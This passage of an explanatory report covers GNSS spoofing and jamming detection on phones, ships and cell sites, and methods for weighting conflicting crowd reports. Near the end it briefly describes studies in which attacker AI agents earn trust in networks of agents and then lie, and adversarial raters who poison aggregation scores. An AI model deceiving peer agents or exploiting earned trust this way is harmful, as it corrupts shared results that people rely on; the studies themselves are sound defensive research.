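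The 200 m limit allows for the low accuracy of network positions, so a shift of 150 m would usually pass. The attack can also corrupt the network position. At Jammertest 2024, Liu and Papadimitratos found that most network positions were within 200 m of the truth under normal conditions, but errors caused by the attacks were mostly between 600 m and 700 m, even though nobody was counterfeiting Wi-Fi. Phones with false satellite positions had apparently corrupted the crowd-sourced databases. A phone that had recovered its true satellite position could then fail the 200 m check because its network position was wrong.

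### Signed satellite messages

A digital signature can prove where a satellite message came from without any comparison between sensors. But Galileo's OSNMA signs only the content of the navigation message, such as the satellite's orbit and clock settings. It does not protect the signal's arrival time, and an error of one millionth of a second in that time changes the measured distance by 300 m.

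The service that Galileo is preparing to close this gap is called SAS. Hackaday's *Defeating Satellite Spoofing With Galileo’s Encryption* (2026) describes how it works:

1. Galileo's ground station selects parts of the secret codes that the satellites are going to broadcast, encrypts them and publishes them.
2. The receiver downloads the encrypted codes in advance.
3. The satellites broadcast the secret codes, and the receiver records the signal without yet being able to interpret it.
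4. Galileo then releases the key on a separate signal.
5. The receiver decrypts the codes, finds them in its recording and calculates its distance from each satellite.

An attacker cannot generate the codes in advance because the key is not yet public. Once the key is published, anyone can generate them, so the receiver needs a trustworthy clock to confirm that it made its recording before then. At Jammertest in September 2026, the European Space Agency used five Galileo satellites to obtain the first position secured this way under spoofing, and its receiver remained stable during the attack. The demonstration used a test receiver, and the method does not yet protect ordinary users.

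Signatures also do not prove that a signal came directly from a satellite. An attacker can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them, signature included. In a more elaborate version, the attacker reads the unpredictable parts of the genuine message as they arrive and copies them into a counterfeit signal. *Satellite Fingerprinting Methods for GNSS Spoofing Detection* warns that message authentication such as Galileo's may not be enough against this second attack. Rebroadcasting adds a delay, which a receiver with an accurate clock may detect, but phone clocks drift.

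Most phone apps cannot check the existing signatures on satellite navigation messages. Argo and colleagues found that many phone chips do not pass these messages to apps, and that many phones get orbit data over the mobile network instead. When Android does provide the messages, they are often only those from GPS, which are unsigned.

### The Guardian Positioning System

The cross-sensor tests above usually treat one source as the suspect and another as the reference. Liu and Papadimitratos designed their Guardian Positioning System for an attacker who may falsify any of the radio signals, or several at once. It extends a method from satellite receivers called RAIM (receiver autonomous integrity monitoring), which calculates the position repeatedly from different groups of satellites. If leaving out one satellite moves the position a long way, that satellite is suspect. Guardian applies the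 idea to Wi-Fi access points, mobile masts and Bluetooth devices as well:

1. It collects satellite distances, and estimates the distances to nearby transmitters from their signal strengths.
2. It forms many subsets of these measurements. The satellite subsets are combinations of whole systems, such as GPS with Galileo. Each of the others contains at least three transmitters, the minimum for a position.
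3. It calculates a position from each subset, using a random half of them to save time.
4. It smooths each series of positions over time and requires the result to stay close to the movement that the phone's own sensors recorded.
5. It turns each smoothed position into a bell curve, wide if the position is uncertain and narrow if it is precise.
6. It reads off how high each curve is at the position that apps are about to receive. It averages these heights within each kind of source and then across the kinds, by multiplying and taking roots. The lower the result, the higher the attack score, and a score above the threshold triggers an alarm.

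Averaging in two stages gives Wi-Fi one share of the result however many access points the phone detects. The subsets help because some will contain no false data. Ten genuine access points and five counterfeit ones form 32,647 subsets of three or more, of which 968 are entirely genuine, 16 are entirely counterfeit and the rest are mixed. If the attacker has ten access points and only five genuine ones remain, the two counts swap. Guardian therefore needs enough genuine signals to remain, and its designers argue that an attacker could hardly jam them all.

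Liu and Papadimitratos tested it on two datasets. For the first, they recorded 68 drives at Jammertest 2024 with four models of Android phone. The organisers attacked only satellite signals and left some satellite systems alone, so the researchers could use those systems to find the car's true position. They counted a satellite position as spoofed if it was more than 30 m from that position. For the second, they recorded three walks of about 1.5 km each in Stockholm with one phone and simulated a coordinated attack on them. They replayed the satellite signals inside a shielded box and added the false Wi-Fi, cell and Bluetooth readings to the recorded data, so no bystander's phone was affected.

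On the Jammertest drives, with a false alarm rate of 10%, Guardian detected 86% of the spoofed intervals when it used a quarter of the subsets and 90% when it used all of them. With false alarm rates between 5% and 10%, it improved the detection rate by 18% to 24% over tests that relied on Google's combined location or on the network position. On the Stockholm walks, it improved the detection rate by up to 58%, but this comparison excluded Google's location because the phone could not obtain a valid one in the box.

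Guardian took an average of four seconds to detect an attack, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 56 m. Each calculation took less than a second on two of the phones tested, so the method is fast enough to run continuously. The 10% false alarm rate is the larger obstacle, because the phone would display a warning for about six minutes of every hour without an attack. An app could wait for several alarms in a row, but that would add to the delay.

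The results for coordinated attacks also rest on only three walks with one phone, in a city with many transmitters. On a country road with two access points in range, Guardian could not form any Wi-Fi subsets. Liu and Papadimitratos call for tests with fewer network signals and with subtler attacks, including drifts slow enough to stay under the threshold.

### Learned detectors and unfamiliar attacks

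Researchers have also trained neural networks to recognise spoofing, and these perform very well when the test attacks resemble the training ones. Zelinka, Kost and Hrúz (2025), in *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, report an error rate of 0.16% on attacks from their own simulator, which also produced the training data. *Meta-Learning Based Radio Frequency Fingerprinting for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) criticises an earlier detector, which was about 98% accurate, because its developers never tested it on data collected under different conditions.

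A detector's accuracy can fall sharply in conditions that differ from those it was trained in. A network may learn the peculiarities of one receiver, building or transmitter instead of the properties that distinguish real signals from false ones. In *IriSig-Spoof* (2026), detectors trained on one or two indoor arrangements of the spoofer were nearly perfect in those arrangements but much worse outdoors or when something blocked the direct path.

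The same study also tested a detector that was trained without any spoofed signals and rejected unfamiliar transmitters. Its ranking score was close to 0.97 everywhere, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But when the researchers allowed only 1% of genuine signals to set off an alarm, it caught fewer attacks outdoors, particularly with the spoofer 50 m away. A detector can rank signals well on average and still miss attacks at the strict threshold that a continuously running test needs.

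One proposed remedy is to build the physics into the training. Ma and Zhang, in *A Physics-Informed Residual and Particle Swarm Optimization Framework* (2025), calculated how far the measurements departed from physical consistency and gave the results to their model as additional inputs. But a model can learn to ignore an input. Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology instead added a training penalty for answers that contradicted the agreement between code and carrier, on top of the usual penalty for wrong answers.

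Their paper appeared in the journal *Satellite Navigation* in June 2026. According to a press release, AlphaGalileo's *Teaching AI the laws of navigation* (2026), the network averaged over 98% accuracy in scenarios like those it had trained on and retained more than 92.7% of that accuracy in ten unfamiliar ones. Another version of the release, on EIN Presswire, wrongly gives the second figure as an accuracy of over 92%. With a baseline of 98%, retaining 92.7% would mean an accuracy of about 91%, or roughly one wrong answer in 11.

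That is still a large improvement on ordinary networks, whose accuracy in unfamiliar scenarios can drop to about 50%, the same as guessing between two answers. On the retention measure, the new network beat a standard one of similar design by 23.5% and the traditional code-and-carrier test by 46.2%. The latter result shows that the physical rule alone does not explain the network's success. The researchers have not yet solved the case of a receiver that is switched on during an attack and has no genuine signals for comparison.

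Defenders can also retrain the detector for each new setting. In *A cross scenario GNSS spoofing detection method* (2025), retraining with 5% of the labelled data from a new setting raised accuracy by up to 10.54%. But this requires correctly labelled recordings of attacks in that setting, which defenders can rarely get before the first attack.

A drone study at East Texas A&M University used data from 96 real flights, 42 normal and 54 under controlled spoofing. Harrison (2026) explains in *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones* that the team set aside 22 whole flights for testing. Consecutive readings from one flight are nearly alike, so if the team had divided the readings at random, the models would have trained on near copies of the test data.

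The researchers compared eight models, and the best were pretrained on large collections of other time-series data. One of these, Chronos, scored 97.5% with only ten consecutive readings. This score combines the share of spoofed sequences that a model catches with its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. It does not determine the false alarm rate, which also depends on the number of normal sequences tested. For example, a model that catches 975 of 1,000 spoofed sequences and raises 25 false alarms scores 97.5%. Its false alarm rate is 2.5% if the test included 1,000 normal sequences, but 25% if it included 100.

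The models used measurements of how the drone moved, not GPS data, so they were probably detecting how it reacted to false positions, for example by turning to correct its course. A phone does not control its carrier's movements in this way, so the method may not transfer to phones. The 22 test flights were not used in training, but they came from the same public dataset as the training flights and may have involved the same kinds of attack. The team has so far analysed only recordings and plans to run the checks in flight next.

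The number of readings in such studies can make the evidence look stronger than it is. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests its detector on 10,813 short windows of data, but they come from only three segments of driving. Another test, on a separate dataset, uses one drive with two attacks, so its detection-delay figures depend on two events.

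## Comparing many devices with each other and with satellite images

Tests inside one receiver can show that its position is wrong, but seldom why. Comparing data from many receivers can help identify the cause, because interference affects every receiver in an area. The reported positions of nearby ships then jump at the same time, often to the same false place, whereas when one ship falsifies its own position, usually only that ship's position jumps.

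Suppose faults silence a ship in 1% of half-hours. If the faults are independent, the chance that five particular ships all fall silent in the same half-hour is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. Faulty receivers are also unlikely to report the same false position by chance. If two of them each reported a random point within the same circle of 50 km radius, the points would be within 10 m of each other about once in 25 million cases, or (10/50,000)².

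Such coincidences show a common cause. It may be interference, but the same shore antenna may instead have received all the ships' messages, or one person may have made them all up.

### SeaSpoofFinder

Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026), in *SeaSpoofFinder*, describe a public tool that searches AIS for jumps in position shared by several ships. From mid-December 2025 to mid-February 2026, they collected broadcasts received by shore stations, which have a typical range of about 200 km. They wanted as little filtering as possible because some providers remove implausible positions before selling the data.

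The tool first examines each ship separately and keeps a jump only if it meets six conditions:

1. The distance between two consecutive positions exceeds a limit.
2. The speed needed to cover that distance also exceeds a limit.
3. The jump does not run almost exactly north–south or east–west. AIS sends latitude and longitude as separate numbers, so an error in one of them moves a ship along a single axis.
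4. None of the coordinates is zero.
5. Both messages contain a valid number of seconds, from 0 to 59.
6. The ship's identity number does not end in 000000 or 999999. These endings often indicate placeholders, which may come with names such as "NATO SHIP".

The tool then compares pairs of ships and keeps their jumps if the jumps started within about 10 km of each other and ended within about 10 m. A ship jumps to a false position when it enters the affected area and back to its true one when it leaves, so the tool also tests the jumps in reverse.

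The remaining jumps recurred near Kaliningrad, St Petersburg, Murmansk and the Black Sea ports of Novorossiysk and Sevastopol. In Haifa harbour, ships' reported positions often jumped to a point near the same Jordanian airport that Raymaker and colleagues had found in data from a year earlier. Near Kaliningrad and Novorossiysk, several ships at a time appeared on the same smooth circle. Uneven circles off Haifa, usually with one ship each, were probably real manoeuvres such as fishing.

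The tool also raised many false alarms around Amsterdam, in a pattern that seemed to repeat daily. One apparent cause was a data fault that makes a ship's position jump back to the port it left. When this happened to one ship at Fort Lauderdale in Florida, the comparison between ships removed the false jump. But if several ships from the same port have the fault, their jumps start close together and end close together, so they look like spoofing. Winkel and colleagues therefore recommend that a person review the results.

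The size of an affected area is also hard to measure. Over three days in January 2026, no ship reported a position from an area of about 25 by 50 km near St Petersburg. Interference could explain this, but so could poor reception by the shore stations.

### Coherence across vessels in Korean waters

SeaSpoofFinder needs a jump, so it cannot detect jamming that merely stops ships from reporting. The method that Park and colleagues published in March 2026 looks for both jumps and silences. It has three stages:

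1. It removes messages affected by shared identity numbers or late retransmission.
2. It marks suspicious events on each ship. A jump counts if it implies a speed of at least 30 m/s (58 knots) relative to the position predicted from the ship's earlier motion. A silence counts if it lasts longer than both 60 seconds and three times the ship's usual interval between messages.
3. It groups suspicious events that lie within 10 km and 30 minutes of each other. A group needs at least five such events, must involve several ships, and must affect at least 60% of the ships there. In a group of silences, messages from outside the area must also continue to arrive, because otherwise the receiving network may have failed.

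The comparison between ships eliminated nearly all the suspicious cases among the 37,460 ships in the data:

| | Ships with jumps | Ships with silences |
|---|---|---|
| After the second stage | 5,242 (14%) | 24,420 (65%) |
| In a final group | 134 (0.4%) | 340 (0.9%) |

Seventy-six ships with persistent faults produced 86% of the roughly one million suspicious jumps. One reported positions in the same wrong area on all 47 days it broadcast. The 48 groups consistent with spoofing contained only 424 jumps, so a system that just counted jumps would have found mostly faulty equipment.

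The most convincing example of this method comes from southwest of Jeju Island, where five ships within about 10 km of one another stopped reporting for 16 minutes on 26 December 2024. Messages from 356 other ships within about 150 km continued to arrive. This makes a general network failure or five separate faults unlikely, although AIS data alone cannot prove that somebody was jamming satellite signals.

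The evidence for a spoofing event on 2 December is weaker. The reported positions of two ships within about 2 km of each other repeatedly jumped by around 200 m over five and a half hours, but those of a third ship in the same area did not. Park and colleagues interpret this as local interference, because a network fault would probably have affected all three ships. But we might also expect interference that reached two of the ships to reach the third. The case only just passed the 60% rule, with two of three ships affected, and Raymaker and colleagues' 5 km threshold would have excluded it.

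### Two ships with one identity number

Tracking software uses the radio identity number to decide which messages belong to the same ship. If two ships 100 km apart use the same number and their messages arrive alternately, ten seconds apart, the software shows one ship moving back and forth between the two positions at 36,000 km/h, even though both ships reported their true positions.

A few shared identity numbers can dominate the data. Park and colleagues removed 976,820 messages that they attributed to only 144 shared numbers. The removed messages were almost as numerous as the suspicious jumps that remained for all other ships.

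To find shared numbers, their program divides the messages under each number into separate tracks, linking points that lie within 3.6 km and 15 minutes of each other. It ignores tracks with fewer than 20 messages or shorter than five minutes. If two of the remaining tracks overlap in time, two ships may be using the number. But spoofing can also produce overlapping tracks if a receiver alternates between its true position and a false one. The program therefore checks whether other identity numbers nearby have overlapping tracks at about the same time. If they do, it keeps the messages as possible evidence of interference. Otherwise, it removes them.

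This rule discards real spoofing that affects only one ship. Park and colleagues accept that loss because they are looking for regional interference, but an analyst investigating a single tanker would need to keep those messages.

Raymaker and colleagues also check the details sent with the number. If the name, call sign or flag changes while the number stays the same, they conclude that different ships are probably using it. If the details stay the same but the position is often wrong, they suspect a faulty transmitter. A ship that copies all of another's details would pass this check, and if the other ship has been scrapped, as the Jamal had been, there is no second track to reveal the deception.

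### How many detections are genuine

Park and colleagues could not calculate their method's precision because nobody knows which of its detections were real. South Korea's military had announced GPS jamming in early November 2024 that affected ships and dozens of aircraft, so there was real interference during the study period, but the announcement was not detailed enough to match individual events. According to Park and colleagues, none of the 44 studies in a 2022 review of AIS anomaly detection reported a test against confirmed interference either.

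Raymaker and colleagues ran their method on 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing. It flagged fewer than 0.1% of ships at the median port and no more than 1% at any port. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of all 367,000 ships, 367 of the 2,663 ships it flagged worldwide (14%) would be false alarms. This estimate is rough because errors may be more or less common outside ports.

They also compared the 31 zones they found with outside reports. Thirteen matched documented spoofing, nine had a distinctive pattern but no outside confirmation, and the other nine had only suggestive evidence. If the 13 matches are correct, between 42% and 100% of the zones are genuine.

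One of the confirmed zones is in the Red Sea, where the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in May 2025 after its reported position had shifted onto a false straight line. In January, the reported position of the bulk carrier Charmous had jumped onto a similar line, and at least 11 ships within 50 km had shown the same displacement. The false tracks from the two months had the same latitude to the fifth decimal place, or about a metre, a match that independent faults would be very unlikely to produce.

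An event in the Gulf of Mexico on 31 December 2024 is harder to interpret. The reported positions of almost 200 ships jumped simultaneously along north–south and east–west lines. Raymaker and colleagues consider spoofing the best explanation, and they found the same pattern in public US data. SeaSpoofFinder would have discarded these jumps as probable coordinate errors. Their directions suggest such errors, since a single counterfeit signal normally draws ships towards a common position. But their timing suggests a shared cause, which could be spoofing or a data collection fault. The US data makes a fault at one supplier less likely, unless both data sets relied on some of the same receiving stations.

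### Phones as interference detectors

Aircraft also broadcast their positions, and public interference maps such as GPSJAM and GPSwise use those broadcasts (Barodzka, 2026, *ADS-B Data Analysis for GNSS Interference Mapping*). These maps have no data where no aircraft are flying, but phones could fill some of the gaps. In 2018 and again in 2022, an advisory board to the US government recommended a national detection network based on mobile technology, according to GPS World's *Experts urge jamming detection network*.

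Individual phones can detect strong jamming. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested an app on two Android models for *Monitoring Radio Frequency Interference Affecting GNSS Using Android Smartphones* (2026). The app records how far each phone turns down its amplifier from its normal setting. During strong jamming at Jammertest 2024, the setting on the main civilian frequency fell by 30 decibels (dB) on one phone and about 20 dB on the other. That difference of roughly 10 dB is about a factor of ten in power, so a map based on the raw numbers would show one attack at two very different strengths.

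Small changes may have harmless causes. On the centre's campus in Italy, the setting dropped by about 3 dB inside the fire station, probably because of communication equipment there. The app warns only of changes above 5 dB, which would avoid a false alarm here but could miss weak jamming.

Several phones can also help locate a jammer. *Participatory Detection and Localization of a GNSS Jammer* (Olsson, Nilsson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method based on jamming power falling with the square of the distance in open terrain. If a moving phone receives four times as much power at one point as at another, the first point is half as far from the jammer. The possible jammer positions that fit those two readings lie on a circle, and readings from other points and phones narrow the possibilities. The program searches for the jammer position that best explains all the readings. It uses changes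 from each phone's own baseline, so the phones do not need to report power on the same scale.

In the main test, one phone in a shielded box received simulated signals for eight different journeys, some more than 5 km from the jammer. With data from six to eight journeys, the program located the jammer with a median error of about 50 to 60 m when it used the satellite signals' strength relative to noise. Averaging the positions of the phones that detected jamming gave an error of about 600 m with all eight journeys. Estimates based on amplifier settings were less reliable, and obstacles that weakened the jamming by different amounts also increased the errors.

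Olsson and colleagues then walked around an open field with three phones of different makes. One phone reported an amplifier setting of zero most of the time, so they used its signal-to-noise readings instead. When the phones surrounded the jammer, the program's median error was a couple of metres, but a simple average of the phones' positions was more accurate. When all three phones stayed on one side of the jammer, the average was always on that side too, while the program could place the jammer beyond the phones. The researchers assumed that a separate security system would exclude dishonest contributors. Without one, somebody could use invented phones to add a nonexistent jammer to the map, much as others added fake traffic jams to Waze.

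The company Zephr sent six phones to Ukraine and tested them on drones, in cars and on stands near the front in Donetsk (Defense One, 2024). Zephr says it could tell when one or more of the phones was under attack by comparing reception between them.

*Field Detection of GNSS Interference Using Smartphones at Jammertest 2025* (2026) describes the Joint Research Centre's later tests of a phone app, CrowdShield, on the ground, in moving cars and on an aircraft. In the air, the phones provided information about a jammer that the aircraft's own broadcasts did not contain. All these tests used phones that the researchers or their partners controlled, so they do not show how accurate a map would be if it used thousands of volunteers' phones of different models, some in pockets and some indoors. In the study of the two Android models, the centre listed larger trials as future work.

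### Cell sites

Mobile network sites avoid some of these problems because they stay in one place. The antenna's true position is known, so if its satellite-derived position moves by 100 m, the whole change is an error. Comparing it with a neighbouring site can then show whether the error is local.

The Austrian operator A1 is testing this idea with the equipment maker Nokia and the Finnish company Skyfora. Mobile Europe's *A1's mobile network to detect possible jamming or spoofing of GPS* reports that the system analyses satellite signals at selected sites in Austria and Slovenia and compares anomalies between locations. It builds on equipment that already uses such signals to measure the atmosphere. A1's *Releases overview* presents these measurements as a way to improve weather forecasts in the Alps.

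The companies say the system can identify affected areas in near real time and with high geographical resolution. Their announcement gives no detection rate, false alarm rate or example of interference the network has found. The trial involves only "a handful of cellular sites", according to Telecompaper's *A1 deploys GNSS tampering detection on mobile network*. A trial that small can show that the equipment works, but not that a national network could locate a jammer.

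Another Austrian company, Dimetor, is developing a similar service with support from the European Space Agency (ESA). ESA's *No signal left behind* (2026) suggests that the service could map interference across whole countries. The project began on 9 March 2026 and is due to last 12 months, according to ESA's *Real-time detection and localization of GNSS spoofing and jamming using telecom infrastructure*.

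ESA reports that dedicated monitoring stations in Amsterdam and Trondheim played a key role in tracing interference across Europe, Greenland and Canada to a Russian military satellite system. A transmitter on the ground could not have covered such a large area because the curve of the Earth would have blocked its signal.

### The false naval tracks of 2021

Comparing devices does not help when one forger invents a whole group that moves plausibly. In February 2021, AIS showed nine Swedish naval vessels on manoeuvres south of Karlskrona, but the Swedish Navy confirmed that the positions were false. The tracks contained no impossible jumps for SeaSpoofFinder or the Korean method to group.

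Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes how analysts found a pattern in the technical content of false AIS messages and searched a global AIS database for it. Nearly 100 naval vessels, mostly American and European, had track segments with the same pattern between August 2020 and July 2021.

The analysts then needed evidence from outside AIS. They first checked that each identity number belonged to the right warship by comparing the ship's past AIS port visits with dated photographs that ship enthusiasts had posted online. Next, they looked for satellite images taken while the ship was broadcasting and checked its reported position against them. This comparison is most precise when broadcasts arrived just before and just after the image was taken. The images came from two European satellite systems, Sentinel-1 (radar) and Sentinel-2 (optical).

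The analysts confirmed false positions for 15 vessels from seven countries. The ship was missing in every suspicious segment they could compare with an image. When they checked periods in which the same vessels were sending normal messages, they found a ship at the reported position each time. The satellites could therefore detect these ships, so their absence from the other images was strong evidence that the reported positions were false.

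One of the 15 was the USNS Bruce C. Heezen, a 100 m American survey ship. Its AIS track passed through the North Sea on 18 September 2020, but a radar image showed no ship there. The image clearly showed two fishing trawlers nearby, 27 m and 35 m long. The track entered the Baltic on 23 September, and four days later the ship sent a normal position near Virginia. The journey is roughly 7,000 km, so the ship would have had to average about 39 knots.

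Most of the other suspected vessels remained unconfirmed, often because no satellite had taken an image at the right time. If the 15 confirmed vessels are typical, the message pattern is a reliable sign of forgery. If only 80% of the flagged vessels had false tracks, the chance of finding false tracks for all 15 would be 3.5% (0.8¹⁵). But the vessels with suitable images were not a random sample, so the others could differ.

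Another clue was that only shore antennas, and no satellites, had received the suspicious messages. An antenna in Gdynia, Poland, had supposedly picked up a ship near Kiel, more than 300 miles away, although the normal range is at most about 60 miles. The analysts had seen the same problem in the tracks of imaginary yachts that somebody had fed from a sailing simulation into a public AIS site. But a range check would not have caught all the false naval positions, because nearby antennas had supposedly received some of them.

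### The limits of image matching

Satellites may miss a short deception. Sentinel-1 passes over a given place in Europe about every two days, so a three-hour false track has about a 6% chance (3/48) of coinciding with a pass if their timing is unrelated. The destroyer USS Roosevelt appeared to enter Russian territorial waters near Kaliningrad in November 2020, but the episode was so short that no image was available. Fixed cameras can cover such gaps in a few places. In June 2021, AIS showed the British destroyer HMS Defender sailing from Odessa to Sevastopol, while a live webcam showed it still at the dock.

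Small vessels are harder to rule out. Sentinel-1 reliably detects ships longer than 50 m, though rough seas can interfere. It may also show smaller ones, such as the two trawlers, but a 20 m boat could be present and not appear in the image. Sentinel-2 has a resolution of 10 m, so the same boat would be only about two pixels long.

An image can also appear to confirm a false position because another ship happens to be there. Suppose ships in a busy area are spread at random, averaging one per 100 km². The chance of finding an unrelated ship within 1 km of the false position is about 3%. If a long gap between broadcasts widens the search radius to 5 km, the chance rises to 54%. Comparing lengths would rule out some of these ships, but two tankers of the same class can look alike, and neither a radar echo nor a 10 m optical image shows a ship's name.

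## Estimating how far to trust each source

A satellite image can expose a false ship track because it shows the same water at the same moment. Reports from the public can seldom be checked this way. When several people report whether a road is flooded, some are more careful than others, but nobody can score them without knowing whether the road is flooded. According to *RDPP-TD* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), services that collect measurements from people's phones face the same difficulty, because they cannot tell how good the data is even after it arrives.

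Truth discovery methods combine conflicting reports by estimating how reliable each source is (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015, *A Survey on Truth Discovery*). They estimate the facts and the sources' accuracy together, using only the reports.

### Scoring sources without the answers

The standard method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They wanted to know how often the people who compile patient records make mistakes when nobody knows the patient's true answer. In simplified form, their method has four steps:

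1. Guess the answer to each question, for example by majority vote.
2. Score each source by how often it agrees with the guesses.
3. Guess the answers again, giving more weight to sources with higher scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

For a yes-or-no question, the best weight for a source that is right with probability *p* is its log-odds:

weight = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

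If a source is right 90% of the time, its report is nine times as likely when the reported claim is true as when it is false. If the sources make their mistakes independently, these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) traces this rule for combining reports to a 1982 paper by Nitzan and Paroush, and describes Dawid and Skene's method as a way to approximate it without the true answers.

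| How often the source is right | Weight | Number of 60% sources it can outvote |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 2 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 5 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 11 |

Five sources that are each right 60% of the time have a combined weight of 2.03, slightly less than the 2.20 of a single source that is right 90% of the time. If the five contradict the one about whether a road is flooded, and flooded and open were equally likely beforehand, the more reliable source has only a 54% chance of being right. A source that is right 10% of the time has a weight of −2.20, so its report is evidence for the opposite.

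Suppose five people, A to E, each report on ten roads. On nine of the roads, A and B are right and one of C, D and E is wrong, with each of them wrong three times. On the tenth road, A and B report a flood and the others report none, so the majority vote is "open". Measured against the majority's answers, A and B score 90% and the others 70%. The weights for the tenth road are then 4.39 for "flooded" and 2.54 for "open", so the answer changes to "flooded". In the next round, A and B score 100%, the others score 60%, and nothing changes after that. (A score of 100% would give an infinite weight, so programs keep scores slightly below it.) The result is the most consistent explanation of the reports, but the method has no independent evidence of whether the road is flooded.

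A single score can hide the fact that a source makes more mistakes when one answer is true than when another is. Somebody who reports every puddle as a flood is right about flooded roads and often wrong about open ones. Dawid and Skene's full method therefore estimates each source's error rates separately for each true answer. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compares methods in a simulation with 12 annotators, two of them adversarial. With five labels per item, majority vote was right 87.3% of the time, weighting by a single score 88.1% and Dawid and Skene's method 94.4%. When the annotators' errors depended on the true answer, Dawid and Skene's lead over single-score weighting grew to between 8.7 and 10.6 percentage points.

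*Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to weight sources that report numbers, such as temperatures or positions. The Gaussian truth model estimates each source's variance from its residuals and weights the source by the inverse of that variance. The estimated variance provides the error figure that reports from people lack. The other method, CRH, divides the sum of all sources' squared residuals by one source's own sum and uses the natural logarithm of the result as that source's weight. If the total is 100, a source that contributes 2 gets a weight of 3.9 and one that contributes 20 gets 1.6.

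### Too few shared questions

These methods can score a source only on questions that others have answered too. If each road has only one report, the method's guess for that road is the report itself, so every source gets a perfect score whether or not its reports are true. Short records are also unreliable. A person who is right 60% of the time has a 22% chance of getting three out of three right, but only a 0.6% chance of getting ten out of ten.

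Some methods work fairly well with sparse data. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) tests models that also estimate how difficult each item is, using a labelling dataset with one to four raters per item. These models consistently beat majority vote. But paid annotators usually label many items each, while a witness to a flood may send only one report.

Checking sources against a few known answers can help more than improving the method that combines them. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, asked 13 AI agents built on language models the same multiple-choice questions. On three of four question sets, using 20 known answers to pick the single best agent worked better than every method of combining the agents' answers. On one set, the chosen agent was right 80.5% of the time, against 71.1% for Berti-Equille's own method without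 known answers. Adding the known answers to that method as fixed points hardly helped. Traffic and flood systems can rarely pick one source, because no driver covers every road, but a few roads with sensors would still show which contributors to believe elsewhere.

The same experiment shows how much Dawid and Skene's method depends on sources making independent errors. Six of the 13 agents ran on one weak model and made similar mistakes, and on one question set the method scored 50.0%, against 62.4% for majority vote. With 13 simulated sources that erred independently, it scored 99.2%, against 97.8% for majority vote.

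### Good scores spent on one lie

Many services carry contributors' scores over from one task to the next as a reputation. Wu, Xie and colleagues argue that judging contributors only on the current round lets dishonest ones lie without lasting consequences. By adding past reputation, they improved data quality by up to 33.3% over earlier schemes.

But an attacker can also build up a good reputation before lying. An account that has been right on 99 of 100 routine questions has a weight of 4.60 and can outvote 11 people who are right 60% of the time. If it then lies once and the service finds out, its record becomes 99 out of 101 and its weight falls only to 3.90, still enough to outvote nine of them. If the lie decides the answer, the service counts it as correct and the account's weight rises.

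*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) tested such attacks on networks of AI agents that rate one another. The attacker gave correct answers during a warm-up period, then lied. When the network froze its trust scores after the warm-up, the attack succeeded far more often than in a network without trust scores. Continuing to update the scores largely restored the protection.

A source can also earn its reputation on a different kind of task from the one it is now trusted with. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) examines a system that assigns tasks to agents according to their records and lets success at one skill raise an agent's rating for another. An incompetent agent could collect easy successes and then receive hard tasks. Sharing 24 easy successes among several false identities did not weaken the attack. The attack failed when the attacker also had a record on the hard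 task, because its real failures there counted against it. For public reports, this supports scoring each skill separately, since a driver with a long record of accurate speed readings has not shown any skill at judging flood damage. Capping each account's weight also helps. With a cap of 2.20, six people who are each right 60% of the time can outvote any single account.

Scores imported from another service deserve particular caution. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) hired people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label Reddit posts, and accepted only workers with an approval rate of at least 98%. Several prolific workers still labelled posts without reading them. Employers on the site often approve bad work because they fear poor reviews from workers, so a high rate was weak evidence of careful work. The study found the careless workers by comparing each worker's labels with the majority label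 from the seven others who had labelled the same post, and removed anyone who agreed less than 25% of the time.

### Poisoning the scores

That comparison works against lazy workers because they don't try to agree with anyone. Even deliberate liars may do limited damage if they are crude. In *STABLEVAL* (2026), Dawid and Skene's method kept the lowest error of the three methods tested when up to 40% of annotators were adversarial, while majority vote got much worse.

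Fang and colleagues studied attackers who adapt their behavior to how sources are scored. One of their datasets contains 700 short texts that 38 people had rated for emotion on a scale from −100 to 100, with ten ratings per text. The simulated attackers knew the aggregation method and all the genuine ratings. They raised their weights by agreeing with the majority on texts where they had little chance of changing the result, then used those weights to try to change the results on the other texts.

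When 10% of the raters were malicious, or one false rating alongside ten genuine ones, the average squared change in the results for the targeted texts was 93.69, or about 9.7 points on the scale. Random false ratings had only a slight effect. When 20% were malicious, the false raters received higher weights than the genuine ones, so a low score was no longer a useful warning. Attackers who could see fewer of the genuine ratings did less damage, but many public platforms publish their contributors' data.

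Fang and colleagues also tested two defences:

- Median of weighted averages: the server sorts the reports on an item by value, divides them into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. If six thermometers read 20°C and three false ones report 35°C, three groups of three give 20, 20 and 35, and the median is 20. A plain average would be 25.
- Removal by influence: the server removes the contributors whose absence would change the results most. This worked better in the tests, but it requires knowing how many attackers there are. It could also remove an honest expert who disagrees with a careless crowd.

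On a dataset of temperature forecasts where 30% of the sources were malicious, the median method still had an average squared error of 14.57, which corresponds to a typical error of nearly 4 degrees. No method of this kind works once most reports are dishonest.

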